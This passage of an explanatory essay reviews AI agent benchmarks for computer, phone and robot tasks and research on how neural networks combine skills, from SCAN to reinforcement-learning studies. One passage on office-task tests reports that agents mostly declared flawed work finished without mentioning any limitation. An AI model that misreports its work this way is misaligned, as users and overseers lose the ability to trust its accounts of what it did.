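Today's systems can do this on a screen. A single multimodal model can take in a picture of the tablet's display, find the dog among the photographs, write a sentence about it and operate the on-screen buttons. Companies now sell agents that do this kind of task. Using a physical tablet is harder because the system also needs a robotic hand.

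### Following an agent through the task

Suppose the instruction is to find the photograph of the dog and send it to Anna with a sentence about it. The agent works in rounds. Ordinary software takes a screenshot of the tablet and adds it to the model's input. The model produces a few words of reasoning and then an action, such as a tap at a particular point. The software carries out the action, waits for the display to settle and takes a new screenshot. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, write a round as

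R = (S, T, A)

where S is the state of the screen, T is the model's thinking and A is the action. In round t, the model's output depends on the instruction g and on everything that has happened so far:

(g, S₁, T₁, A₁, …, Sₜ) → (Tₜ, Aₜ)

The weights stay fixed, so anything the agent finds out about this particular tablet is available only through its input. An imaginary run might go like this:

| Round | Screenshot | Reasoning | Action |
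|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | home screen with icons | the pictures are probably in the photo app | tap its icon |
| 2 | twenty small photographs, no dog | there may be more further down | swipe up |
| 3 | more photographs, one of a dog in a paddling pool | this is the right one | tap it |
| 4 | the dog fills the screen | the sharing button is at the top | tap it |
| 5 | a list of people | Anna is second | tap her name |
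| 6 | a dialog box offering an update | this has nothing to do with the job and covers the message | tap "Later" |
| 7 | a message with the photograph attached | it still needs a sentence | type "Look who found the paddling pool!" |
| 8 | the finished message | the person, picture and sentence are right | tap "Send" |
| 9 | the message marked as sent | nothing is left to do | finish |

No programmer wrote this sequence. The agent swipes in round 2 because the first photographs showed no dog, and it mentions a paddling pool in round 7 because the picture contained one. A network that had all three skills but couldn't combine them would fail at these points. In round 6 the situation changes, and the agent has to deal with the change and then return to the message.

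Small faults add up over nine rounds. If each round goes right 99% of the time and no mistake can be undone, the agent finishes 91% of such jobs. At 95% per round, it finishes 63%. The 73% baseline for three skills was calculated the same way. In practice, the agent can go back if it opens the wrong photograph, but it may not be able to recall a message sent to the wrong person.

### How well agents use computers and phones

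In *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) illustrates its test with a small spreadsheet. The June figures are 130, 52 and 18, and the cell for their total is empty. The agent clicks at the point (210, 237), types 200, presses Enter and ends the task. A program then checks that the saved file has 200 in that cell and that the other cells haven't changed. The agent has to read the figures, add them and point at the right place without being given any text from inside the document.

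The test has 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Three models scored 98%: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the points the leading models lost were on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. Opus 5.5 scored 100% on the other 50. It was also one of five models that lost no points through errors in clicking, typing or saving.

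Artificial Analysis examined the points that seven models lost and found that misreading the screen caused 48% to 100% of the losses, depending on the model. Agents also rarely noticed their mistakes, and in 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, they reported that the work was done without mentioning any limitation. A second try often doesn't help because models tend to get the same items wrong each time, so retries help less than in the first section's example.

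These results are from December 2026, and progress during the year was fast. OSWorld, an older and widely used test, consists of desktop tasks that take a person about two minutes. By June, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a checked version of it. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) assesses the steps taken as well as the result, dividing over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 smaller goals. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% by that measure, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The models' mistakes included badly aimed clicks and actions unrelated to the current goal.

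Phone tests have followed the same course. AndroidWorld runs tasks on a simulated Android phone, and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) says it has reached a "saturation point" for specialised agents on simple tasks within one app. A newer test, MobileWorld, has 201 tasks that take 27.8 steps on average and often involve moving between apps. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports that its agent scored 82.1% on the MobileWorld tasks that need only the screen with a limit of 50 steps, and 85.5% with a limit of 100.

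Simulated phones may be easier for agents to use than real ones. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) describes an agent that scored 82.6% on AndroidWorld, which uses simulated phones, but only 42.0% on a set of tasks on real phones with Chinese apps. The tasks also differed, so the use of real phones may not explain the whole gap.

*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's Dots as assistants inside ChatGPT that can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI released them in September to people paying $100 a month and on 2 December to people paying $20. At launch, each Dot had its own cloud computer and ran on GPT-6 Astra, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026).

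Since November OpenAI has sent different tasks to different models to save computing power, but each model can still handle many kinds of task. One of them, GPT-6.1 Terra, scored 98% on the office tasks. OpenAI's test for such agents includes booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. Forlini reports that on the harder everyday tasks, the newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra. The lower price makes the agents available to more people, but it doesn't show how often they get a job right.

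### When the dialog box appears

Gan and colleagues took 236 Android tasks, about half of them from AndroidWorld, and disrupted an agent while it worked on them. In one condition, a window or alert popped up. In others, the screen froze, a tap landed in the wrong place or the phone jumped to an unrelated app. They designed each disruption so that the task could still be completed, and counted a task as done if the agent succeeded in any of three attempts.

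| | No disturbance | Pop-ups | Frozen screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 94.1% | 93.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | 64.8% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9% | 61.9% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | 55.1% | 50.0% |

Pop-ups made no difference to people, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 87% as many tasks with them as without. Nobody measured window-closing separately, but it is so simple that the model could presumably do it nearly every time if that were the whole task. If so, the loss is a mild failure to combine skills, because the model could do each separately but sometimes failed when it had to close a window during a task.

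When Gan and colleagues trained agents with the disturbances included, the agents largely learned to cope with pop-ups and misplaced taps, but still struggled with frozen screens and other trouble lasting several steps. Because the agents needed practice with pop-ups, this result only partly answers the argument that neural networks lack a toddler's flexibility. The models tested are also several versions behind those of December 2026, so the size of the performance loss may well have changed.

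Longer jobs give agents more chances to run into this kind of trouble. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 jobs that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a guide, collecting receipts from an email account and a bank's website, and finding the employee's details in an old report. While it is working, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. Two people completed each job to confirm it was possible. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the jobs and earned 54.8% of the available credit.

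The length of the tasks alone could explain a completion rate like that. An agent that gets through ten minutes of work without a fatal mistake 85% of the time will get through ten such stretches in a row only 20% of the time, even if it has no difficulty combining skills. Records of the agents' actions are more informative than the completion rate. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that the agents performed individual actions well but dropped requirements stated in the instructions, missed messages that arrived during the job, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent under 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own errors.

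An agent that drops a requirement had the information in its input but didn't use it when it mattered. This is close to what people mean when they say networks can't mix skills as a situation changes. It could also be that keeping track of a long job is its own skill, and the agent is weak at it. The test doesn't show which description is better. Either way, it's hard to attribute the failure to separate training, since the same network reads the instructions, looks at the screen and chooses the clicks.

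Agents improved on this test within two months. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, reports 73% for the agent Sai and 62.57% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in August. The best score more than tripled if those figures count only fully completed jobs, or rose from 55% to 73% if they include partial credit.

### Seeing is often the weak part

Agents that misread spreadsheets have a more basic weakness in visual perception. *BabyVision* (2026) tests this with 388 questions of 22 types that need little or no language, such as spotting the odd one out among similar patterns or following a line through a tangle. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that adults scored 94.1% and the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. On questions that involved counting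 stacked blocks, some of them hidden, adults scored 100% and the best model scored 20.5%.

The researchers also gave a shorter version to 80 children. Three-year-olds averaged about 40%, six-year-olds about 65% and twelve-year-olds about 88%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored about 45%, and most of the other leading models scored below the three-year-olds. The word "toddler" in the headline therefore overstates how well young children do, since even the three-year-olds, the youngest group in the comparison, missed more than half of the questions.

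According to the researchers, models turn a picture into something like a verbal description before they reason about it. A phrase such as "a red car on a road" preserves what matters in many photographs, but no short phrase preserves the exact curve of an edge. This would explain why a model can recognise a dog and still lose track of its lead where it crosses another lead. The detail could also disappear earlier, in the image network or the connector after it, as it seemed to in LLaVA.

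Those models date from around the end of 2025. In a more recent study, *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Four people tried one version of each question without calculators or other tools, and were right 90.8% of the time.

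For this comparison, the researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four people had solved, which raised the human score. They also kept only questions that at least one of a group of slightly older models had got wrong, which probably lowered the models' scores. The best five models still scored higher than the people.

Kelly and colleagues then tested consistency. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a model gets credit for a group only if it answers each variant correctly four times, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models did this for 86% of the groups on average, down from about 97% for single answers. That drop is smaller than it would be if errors were spread at random, because a model that was right 97% of the time would then get 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The models did better because they tended to fail repeatedly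 on a few questions and get the others right every time. The human volunteers didn't take the same consistency test, but a person who is right 90.8% of the time should get even four different questions in a row right only 68% of the time.

Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mainly about positions, directions and paths, or about the number of objects. The authors wrote each question to test one isolated skill, so most of these errors can't be failures to combine skills. The separation isn't perfect, since one question asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign, which takes some counting as well as recognising colours. Still, a model that miscounts mugs when counting is the whole task has a weak part, like network B in the first section.

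Giving a model more time to reason helps little with visual questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 98% to 55% on groups of mathematical and rule-following questions when its reasoning effort was reduced from high to low, but only from 70% to 67% on visual groups. Newer models do better on the visual groups. Claude Fable 5.1 was consistently right on 31% of them, its successor Fable 5.2 on 62%, and GPT-6.2 Astra on 90%. Models still have trouble with pictures that people find easy, and *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses with a separate set of 2,876 questions.

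This weakness matters less for the tablet task than you would expect from the BabyVision scores, because models are good at finding a dog in a photograph. An agent is more likely to make a mistake if it is asked to send the photograph with exactly seven puppies, some of them half hidden behind their mother.

### A real tablet in a real room

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could do well at adult intellectual tasks, such as playing board games, yet lack the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Ma's *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs* gives the usual statement of Moravec's paradox, that high-level reasoning takes little computing while basic sensing and movement take a great deal. Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been evolving eyes and limbs for hundreds of millions of years, and people find seeing and grasping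 easy because the brain handles them unconsciously. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it feels difficult because people are not very good at it.

Kelly and colleagues found the same reversal without using robots. On the full set of questions they first tried on people, scores were lowest for mathematical and rule-following questions (76%) and highest for visual ones (84%). The models scored 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions and 83% on visual ones. The people and the models didn't answer identical sets of questions, so only the ranking of the categories is comparable, but it supports the part of the paradox about perception.

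In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised ten tasks five times each and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task ten times in new rooms with different lighting, layouts and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

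Which tasks GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded at is more informative than its total score. It was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number to the one shown on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. The abacus task requires the model to read the beads, do the sum and move the right beads with the robot's fingers, so its success there is evidence that a neural network can combine perception, reasoning and movement.

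Laundry requires almost no reasoning, yet no model finished with any items in the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got five dishes into the rack. All of them could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing the packages in its way. The obvious explanation for the failures is that the models lack one skill, handling objects that are floppy or awkward to grip. The five practice attempts complicate the comparison with a toddler, because the models had already practised the combination of skills that the abacus task required, though they had practised the laundry just as often.

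Researchers at Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly. When the models instead supervised a controller already trained to move the robot, they could complete real tasks that involved navigation and handling objects. They still had to interpret the scene, decide what to do and respond to what happened, which suggests that their main weakness was in controlling movement rather than in combining those abilities.

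Google DeepMind's newest robot system divides the work in a similar way. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces a vision-language-action model of the same type as π0.5. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each into the right container, with a success rate of 96%. One model kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the robot's arms and hands.

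So two models working together can divide the work that the familiar argument would give to a single flexible mind. Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the 96% was based on, and sorting brackets on a production line involves far fewer surprises than working in a living room. The company also tested the new model on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory, including serving food with tongs and tying a bow on a gift box. Its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than that of an earlier baseline, depending on the kind of task.

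Real robots do worse on harder and more varied jobs, though they are improving quickly. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026), reports on a test by the robotics company XDOF in which a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. The robot succeeded in 41.2% of attempts when controlled by GPT-6.2 Astra, up from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The new model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Other tasks, such as finding a hidden marker pen, following an instruction on a concealed note and pulling a towel to bring a distant soft toy within reach, are closer to what a toddler does all day than spreadsheet work is.

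Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) follows five sets of robot tasks over a longer period. The share of tasks that the best system could complete at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. General-purpose language models ranked first and second, ahead of every network designed for robots. Most tasks on real robots remained unsolved, and the robots were slow.

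Practice on a particular movement, the sort of remedy that network B needed, can also remove a weakness faster than experts expect. In the Scientific American article *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of everyday challenges for these robots said he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. One company's robots learned to put a key in a lock and spread peanut butter by sight alone, though he had thought both tasks would require a sense of touch. Usually, a person guides the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model is then trained on the recordings.

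None of these tests requires a robot to pick up a tablet from a sofa, find the photograph of the dog and say something about it. Pressing a flat screen in a known position is more like playing the toy piano than loading a washing machine, so the best current systems should be able to use a tablet on a stand. If the tablet is face down under a cushion, the robot will probably fail before it sees the photograph.

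## Can networks combine known skills in ways they were not trained on?

There are 3,921,225 ways to choose four skills from a set of 100. Practising each combination once, at one a minute without a break, would take about seven and a half years. The order of the four skills often matters too, which multiplies the number by 24. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) makes the general point that the number of composite tasks grows exponentially with the number of steps, so nobody can train a system on each one from scratch. A network taught all 100 skills will therefore still not have practised most of their combinations.

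If the network fails at those, the cause may be its design, overly narrow training, or too little practice at combining skills.

### The argument from design

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn blamed the design of neural networks for their difficulty in combining known skills. They observed that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised an English phrase book could easily have gaps like that, because you can learn each entry without the others. English speakers don't have these gaps, because they build both sentences from the same parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred that thoughts also have parts, in animals as well as people. They were willing to bet that animals that can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the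 triangle can generally also learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

The design of a neural network doesn't guarantee this. A network might have one unit for John as the person who loves and another for John as the person who is loved, and its design would relate those two units no more closely than it relates either one to a unit for "has a handle". Training might happen to produce a network without gaps, but Fodor and Pylyshyn believed the regularity of thought needed a better explanation than that. They concluded that the mind works on structured symbols, though they accepted that a network could implement such a system. If they are right, joint training does not reliably prevent gaps.

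### Jump twice

Thirty years of experiments on small networks had given mixed results when Lake and Baroni introduced SCAN in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). SCAN is a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left twice, jump once and walk three times. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which process a command one word at a time and were then standard for machine translation.

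| New commands in the test | Best network's score |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 99.8% |
| Requiring more actions than any command in training | 20.8% |
| Combining "turn left", which the network had learned only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combining "jump", which the network had learned only by itself | 1.2% |

In the last test, the training data contained "jump" alone and every kind of command with "walk", "run" and "look". The network could carry out "run twice" but not "jump twice". "Turn left" was easier because the action of turning left also occurred in many other commands, such as "walk left". The network's internal code for "jump" was also less similar to its other codes than the code for "run" was. On a scale where 1 means that two codes point in the same direction, "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73, while "jump" and its closest match had only 0.15.

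Even the successes were strange. One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed at "jump right and turn left". A person who could follow the longer command would very likely be able to follow the shorter one too.

Separate training can't explain these failures, at least in the engineer's sense, because a single network learned all the commands together. But the network had practised "jump" only in isolation, and it needed training on a small sample of combined "jump" commands before it could get most of the others right. With eight different combined commands in the training data, it got 38.3% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4%.

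*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni themselves also raised the question of whether the test is fair, since a network that has only seen "jump" on its own has little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, which an English speaker would already know.

Changing the networks' design helped. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a study in which convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, generalised better on SCAN than recurrent ones, although their mistakes still followed no rule. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports a substantial improvement from a recurrent network that handles syntax and semantics separately. These results suggest that design was part of the problem, but an ordinary design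 could still succeed with better training.

### Learning by walking up to things

*Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiment that Lampinen cites as evidence for richer environments. The experiment tested two networks, with the same design apart from the last layer, on unfamiliar pairings of colour and shape. The agent that walked to the objects scored 100%, and the classifier that chose between them in still pictures scored 80%, where guessing would give 50%.

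Hill and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent's more varied views. An agent that walks towards a ball sees it from many distances and angles, which in effect gives it extra training images. However, the agent learned from rewards and the classifier from labelled examples, so the training method may also have contributed.

Another experiment by Hill and colleagues avoids this problem because every agent learned from rewards. The agents practised picking up ten objects but practised putting only three of them on a bed. When told to put one of the other seven there, agents in a realistic 3D room succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 40% for agents on a flat grid seen from above. When the view of the flat grid moved with the agent, success rose to 60%, so most of the 3D room's advantage seems to have come from the agent's point of view.

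The number of different examples also mattered. Hill and colleagues taught an agent instructions such as "find something that is not a box", then tested "not" with objects it had only been told to find. After practising "not" with six words, the agent was right 40% of the time, worse than guessing. They suspect it had learned "not a box" as a list of the other objects in its exercises. Its score rose to 60% with 40 words and 78% with 100. The network's design stayed the same, so the improvement came from the training. Hill and colleagues stress that the agent was still far from completely systematic, and that even their most realistic room was much simpler than the real world.

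### Practice with words that keep changing

Six years after introducing SCAN, Lake and Baroni got an ordinary network to pass its "jump" test. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 100,000 tasks, each with its own invented language. The network received some worked examples in its input and had to respond to new instructions in the same language. Memorising the words' meanings was useless because they changed from one task to the next. The network could reduce its loss only by working out what each word meant from the examples and then combining the words.

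Lake and Baroni gave the same kind of test to 25 adults. In one version, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Wif blicket dax" means green, red, green, because "blicket" puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, red. Someone who has worked out these rules can interpret "wif blicket dax kiki lug" as blue, green, red, green.

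People got 80.7% of the new instructions right. The best of ten trained networks got 82.4% right when its answers were drawn at random according to the probabilities it gave them, and 100% when it always gave its most probable answer. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, which is less impressive because the researchers had deliberately included such mistakes in its training.

On SCAN's "jump" test, a transformer with ordinary training failed on 99.27% of the commands. Repeatedly changing the words' meanings during training, along with a small change to how the network processed the examples, reduced the failure rate to 0.22%. This is strong evidence against the view that ordinary networks can't combine words systematically. The weights were fixed during the test, so the network was using in-context learning, an ability it had acquired during training.

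The same approach failed on every command in SCAN's test of longer action sequences. The network had learned to fit new words into familiar patterns, but not to produce longer patterns. Lake and Baroni conclude that it does not automatically handle kinds of generalisation it hasn't practised.

Children may also need practice combining skills, and a toddler who combines two for the first time may have already spent two years combining others. Lake and Baroni point out that children are not born with an adult's ability to combine functions, that this ability seems to change considerably between infancy and preschool, and that children become better at learning words as they get older. They don't suggest that children get this practice by solving thousands of artificial grammars.

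### Teaching two skills separately and testing them together

A language model has learned from so much text that it is hard to know which combinations are new to it. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing 25 functions that alter a string of letters and giving them meaningless names such as "func_16". For example, if f reverses a word and g writes it twice, then f(dog) is "god" and g(f(dog)) is "godgod". The researchers first taught a model with 8 billion weights each function separately, until it could apply any of them from the name alone.

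In the second stage, some copies of the model trained with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks only the final answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely. One copy practised single functions and another practised pairs. A third copy learned from the same pairs by imitation, which means the researchers trained it to reproduce the model's correct attempts. All the tests used functions that did not appear in the second stage.

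| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Imitation on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

The copy that practised single functions got about 90% of them right. If combining functions caused no extra errors, it should have scored about 81% with two and 73% with three, as in the example of the toddler's three skills. It scored far below both figures, so this single network failed severely at combining skills even though it had learned every one it needed.

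Practising pairs of functions helped the model with pairs of other functions and with longer chains, so it had learned something general about combining. Most of its remaining mistakes came from misapplying a single function. What it learned also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic on a given set of numbers to reach a target. The model solved 35% of Countdown problems at the third level of difficulty without having practised combinations in that game, provided that it had learned the game's basic skills.

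*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on two separate skills, models often scored over 69% on each, which would predict at least 48% on problems that need both, but they almost always failed to combine them. The exceptions involved skills that were conceptually close. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tested a model on questions that require it to combine facts stored in its weights with new facts in its input. The model scored 90% when fine-tuned on the combined questions, but far lower when fine-tuned on the two skills separately. Reinforcement learning led the model to generalise on the combined questions only when it already had both skills.

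### Imitation and reward

Yuan and colleagues' two methods used the same problems and the same starting model, so neither explains the gap between 64% and 15%. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) looked for an explanation by training a network on an artificial system of symbols in which they could check every step. Imitating successful attempts helped only at first, and the network produced many invalid shortcuts. An attempt can reach the correct answer through faulty steps, and a network that imitates the whole attempt learns those steps too.

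Reinforcement learning first made the basic steps more reliable. The network then began to merge several steps into one larger valid step, which it reused on other problems. Whether it merged steps depended on how the original training had organised the basic steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar results when they trained a language model to simplify logic circuits.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* argues that models trained by imitation often stay close to the solutions they have seen, while reinforcement learning helps them combine familiar steps in new ways. But models can also learn to do this without rewards: Lake and Baroni's transformer learned from correct answers that the researchers supplied, and it generalised well because the tasks changed too often for memorising to work.

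Reward is not always enough, either. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve chains of three to five small algebra problems, using the result of each in the next. Reinforcement learning improved the model only if its earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results likely differ because Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model could probably solve occasionally. A model that never reaches the right answer gets no reward, so training has no successes to reinforce.

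A network that lacks a needed skill can also appear unable to combine skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes research that divided mathematical problem-solving into planning, execution and checking. Reinforcement learning mainly made models more reliable at carrying out solutions they already knew, but they still failed on newer kinds of problem because they planned poorly.

### What practice on single skills leaves out

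*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used tasks such as editing a list. A single-step exercise might be to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined exercise might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Two copies of a model were trained for the same number of training steps, one only on single-step exercises and the other only on combined exercises.

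Training on single steps gave small gains when the combined task repeated one operation, and little or no gain when it mixed insertions with deletions. The hardest task required working out several branches and then merging the results. On that task, every copy of the model was nearly perfect on single steps, but the copy trained only on single steps soon fell to almost zero on the full task as the problems got larger. The copy trained on combined exercises did much better, though it also declined sharply on larger problems. It was generally about as good at single steps as the copy trained only on them.

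He and colleagues explain this with an upper limit on how often a model fails at a combined task:

chance of failure ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on single-step exercises, and C measures how poorly those exercises cover the situations that arise in the combined task. If the exercises cover those situations in the right proportions, C equals the number of steps. A model with a 2% error rate then fails at most 20% of ten-step tasks.

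C can be far larger if the combined task often produces situations that are rare in the exercises. Suppose that 1% of the exercises begin with an awkward list that earlier edits tend to leave behind, and that the model gets 80% of those right and all of the rest. It scores 99.8% on the exercises. If five steps of a ten-step task begin with such a list, the model completes only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the tasks. Here C = 5 / 0.01 = 500, and 500 × 0.002 = 1, so the formula gives no guarantee.

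The model in this example is weak at one skill under conditions that occur mostly in combinations, but it has no special difficulty with combining. It is like the network in the first section that recognised dogs in clean photographs but not on a smudged screen. Some of the failures in these experiments may have the same cause. The merging task is different because the model sometimes has to choose among several steps that are all ready to be done, which never happens in single-step exercises.

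He and colleagues found the same pattern in a small test in which a model had to call one or several software tools. Combined practice helped only modestly with tasks that needed skills the model hadn't learned.

### How much practice is enough?

With 100 skills there are only 4,950 pairs but almost four million sets of four, so it matters whether practice on pairs carries over to longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) tested this with mathematics problems joined so that the answer to one became part of the next. Models that had practised problems joined in pairs did better on problems joined in threes than models that had practised ordinary problems. The score rose from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. Yuan and colleagues' model improved on pairs of functions it had never practised combining, so a network may not need to practise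 all 4,950 pairs.

Some new combinations are harder than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained a model on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown and sorted its solutions by their structure. The model learned to use structures it hadn't seen in training. It mastered balanced ones, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before lopsided ones, and it remained unreliable when most of the calculation was on the right, as in a × (b − (c + d)). This may be because a model that writes from left to right has to choose a before it has worked out the rest.

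Robots have similar trouble. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) cites recent evidence that vision-language-action models can struggle to combine learned skills in new ways. However, the Toyota researchers' robot model managed many new tasks, some of which recombined parts of old ones. One remedy is to have the model attempt new combinations and then train it on the successful attempts. Another, which *Same Scene, Different Task* proposes, is to make better use of the separate skills in existing recordings.

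Most of the language models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 8 billion weights, and larger ones may need less help. He and colleagues cite research in which more data and bigger models led to generalisation to unseen combinations, as long as the training covered the parts well enough. They also cite research in which good coverage was not always enough. The leading models of December 2026 are difficult to test cleanly because outsiders don't know which combinations their training included. An agent that finds the photograph of the dog and sends it to Anna may be combining its skills in a new way, or it may have been trained on hundreds of very similar errands.

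## Do networks adjust when the rules or the surroundings change?

Practicing hundreds of similar tasks on a tablet may not help an agent when an update moves the buttons or reverses what a swipe does. Game-playing networks used to fail after much smaller changes.

### A paddle a few pixels higher

In the video game Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained a network on the standard game using a trial-and-error method called A3C, then tested it on altered versions without further training. They compared it with their own program, which learns cause-and-effect rules about objects and plans backwards from a possible reward.

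| Altered version | A3C network | Cause-and-effect program |
|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 41.4 |
| Extra wall in the middle | 9.6 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that reappear elsewhere | 6.8 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −0.1 |

The A3C network had learned which way to move for each arrangement of pixels. Because the paddle had always been at the same height, training never rewarded the network for separating what the paddle does from where it appears. Hess and colleagues' digit network lacked features that are robust to noise for much the same reason.

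These results are less certain than the table makes them look. Kansky and colleagues didn't report the A3C network's score on the standard game, so the size of its drop is unknown. They also gave it only 200,000 frames of practice, which is very little for this method, and its scores with the raised paddle varied greatly from game to game. Their own program relied on a vision system that had already picked out the objects. When they gave the A3C network similar information, its score with the raised paddle rose to 11.1, but it did no better with the extra wall. The ball and bricks behaved as before in all these versions, so the experiment tested changes in the surroundings but barely tested changes in the rules.

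AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program, was similarly limited at first to the race and maps it had practised with.

### Is a trained network just a store of patterns?

The AI researcher François Chollet has a general explanation for such failures. In his view, a trained network can retrieve patterns it learned in training or blend similar ones, but it has nothing suitable to retrieve when a task is unlike anything in its training. In 2019 he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, whereas most tests measure how well it performs skills it already has. By his standard, superhuman play at Go is weak evidence of intelligence, because a system can reach that level through enough practice without being able to learn anything else quickly.

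Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests based on this idea. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) still applies the argument to language models that answer without reasoning first. It accepts that models that reason first can adapt to some unfamiliar tasks, but only in subjects where they have plenty of knowledge and where a program could check their answers during training.

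This competes with premise 3, because joint training would only make the store bigger. The argument is weakest where it infers fixed behaviour from fixed weights.

### How fixed weights can follow a new rule

A network's output depends on its input as well as its weights, and the input can contain information about the current rule. Take a formula that receives one worked example, x₁ with its answer y₁, and a new number x₂:

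output = (y₁ / x₁) × x₂

If the example is 2 → 6, the formula triples the new number, so 4 becomes 12. If the example is 2 → 10, it multiplies the new number by five, so 4 becomes 20. The formula stays the same, but the example determines which rule it applies. In-context learning works on the same principle, except that a network replaces the formula and the example may be replaced by thousands of words.

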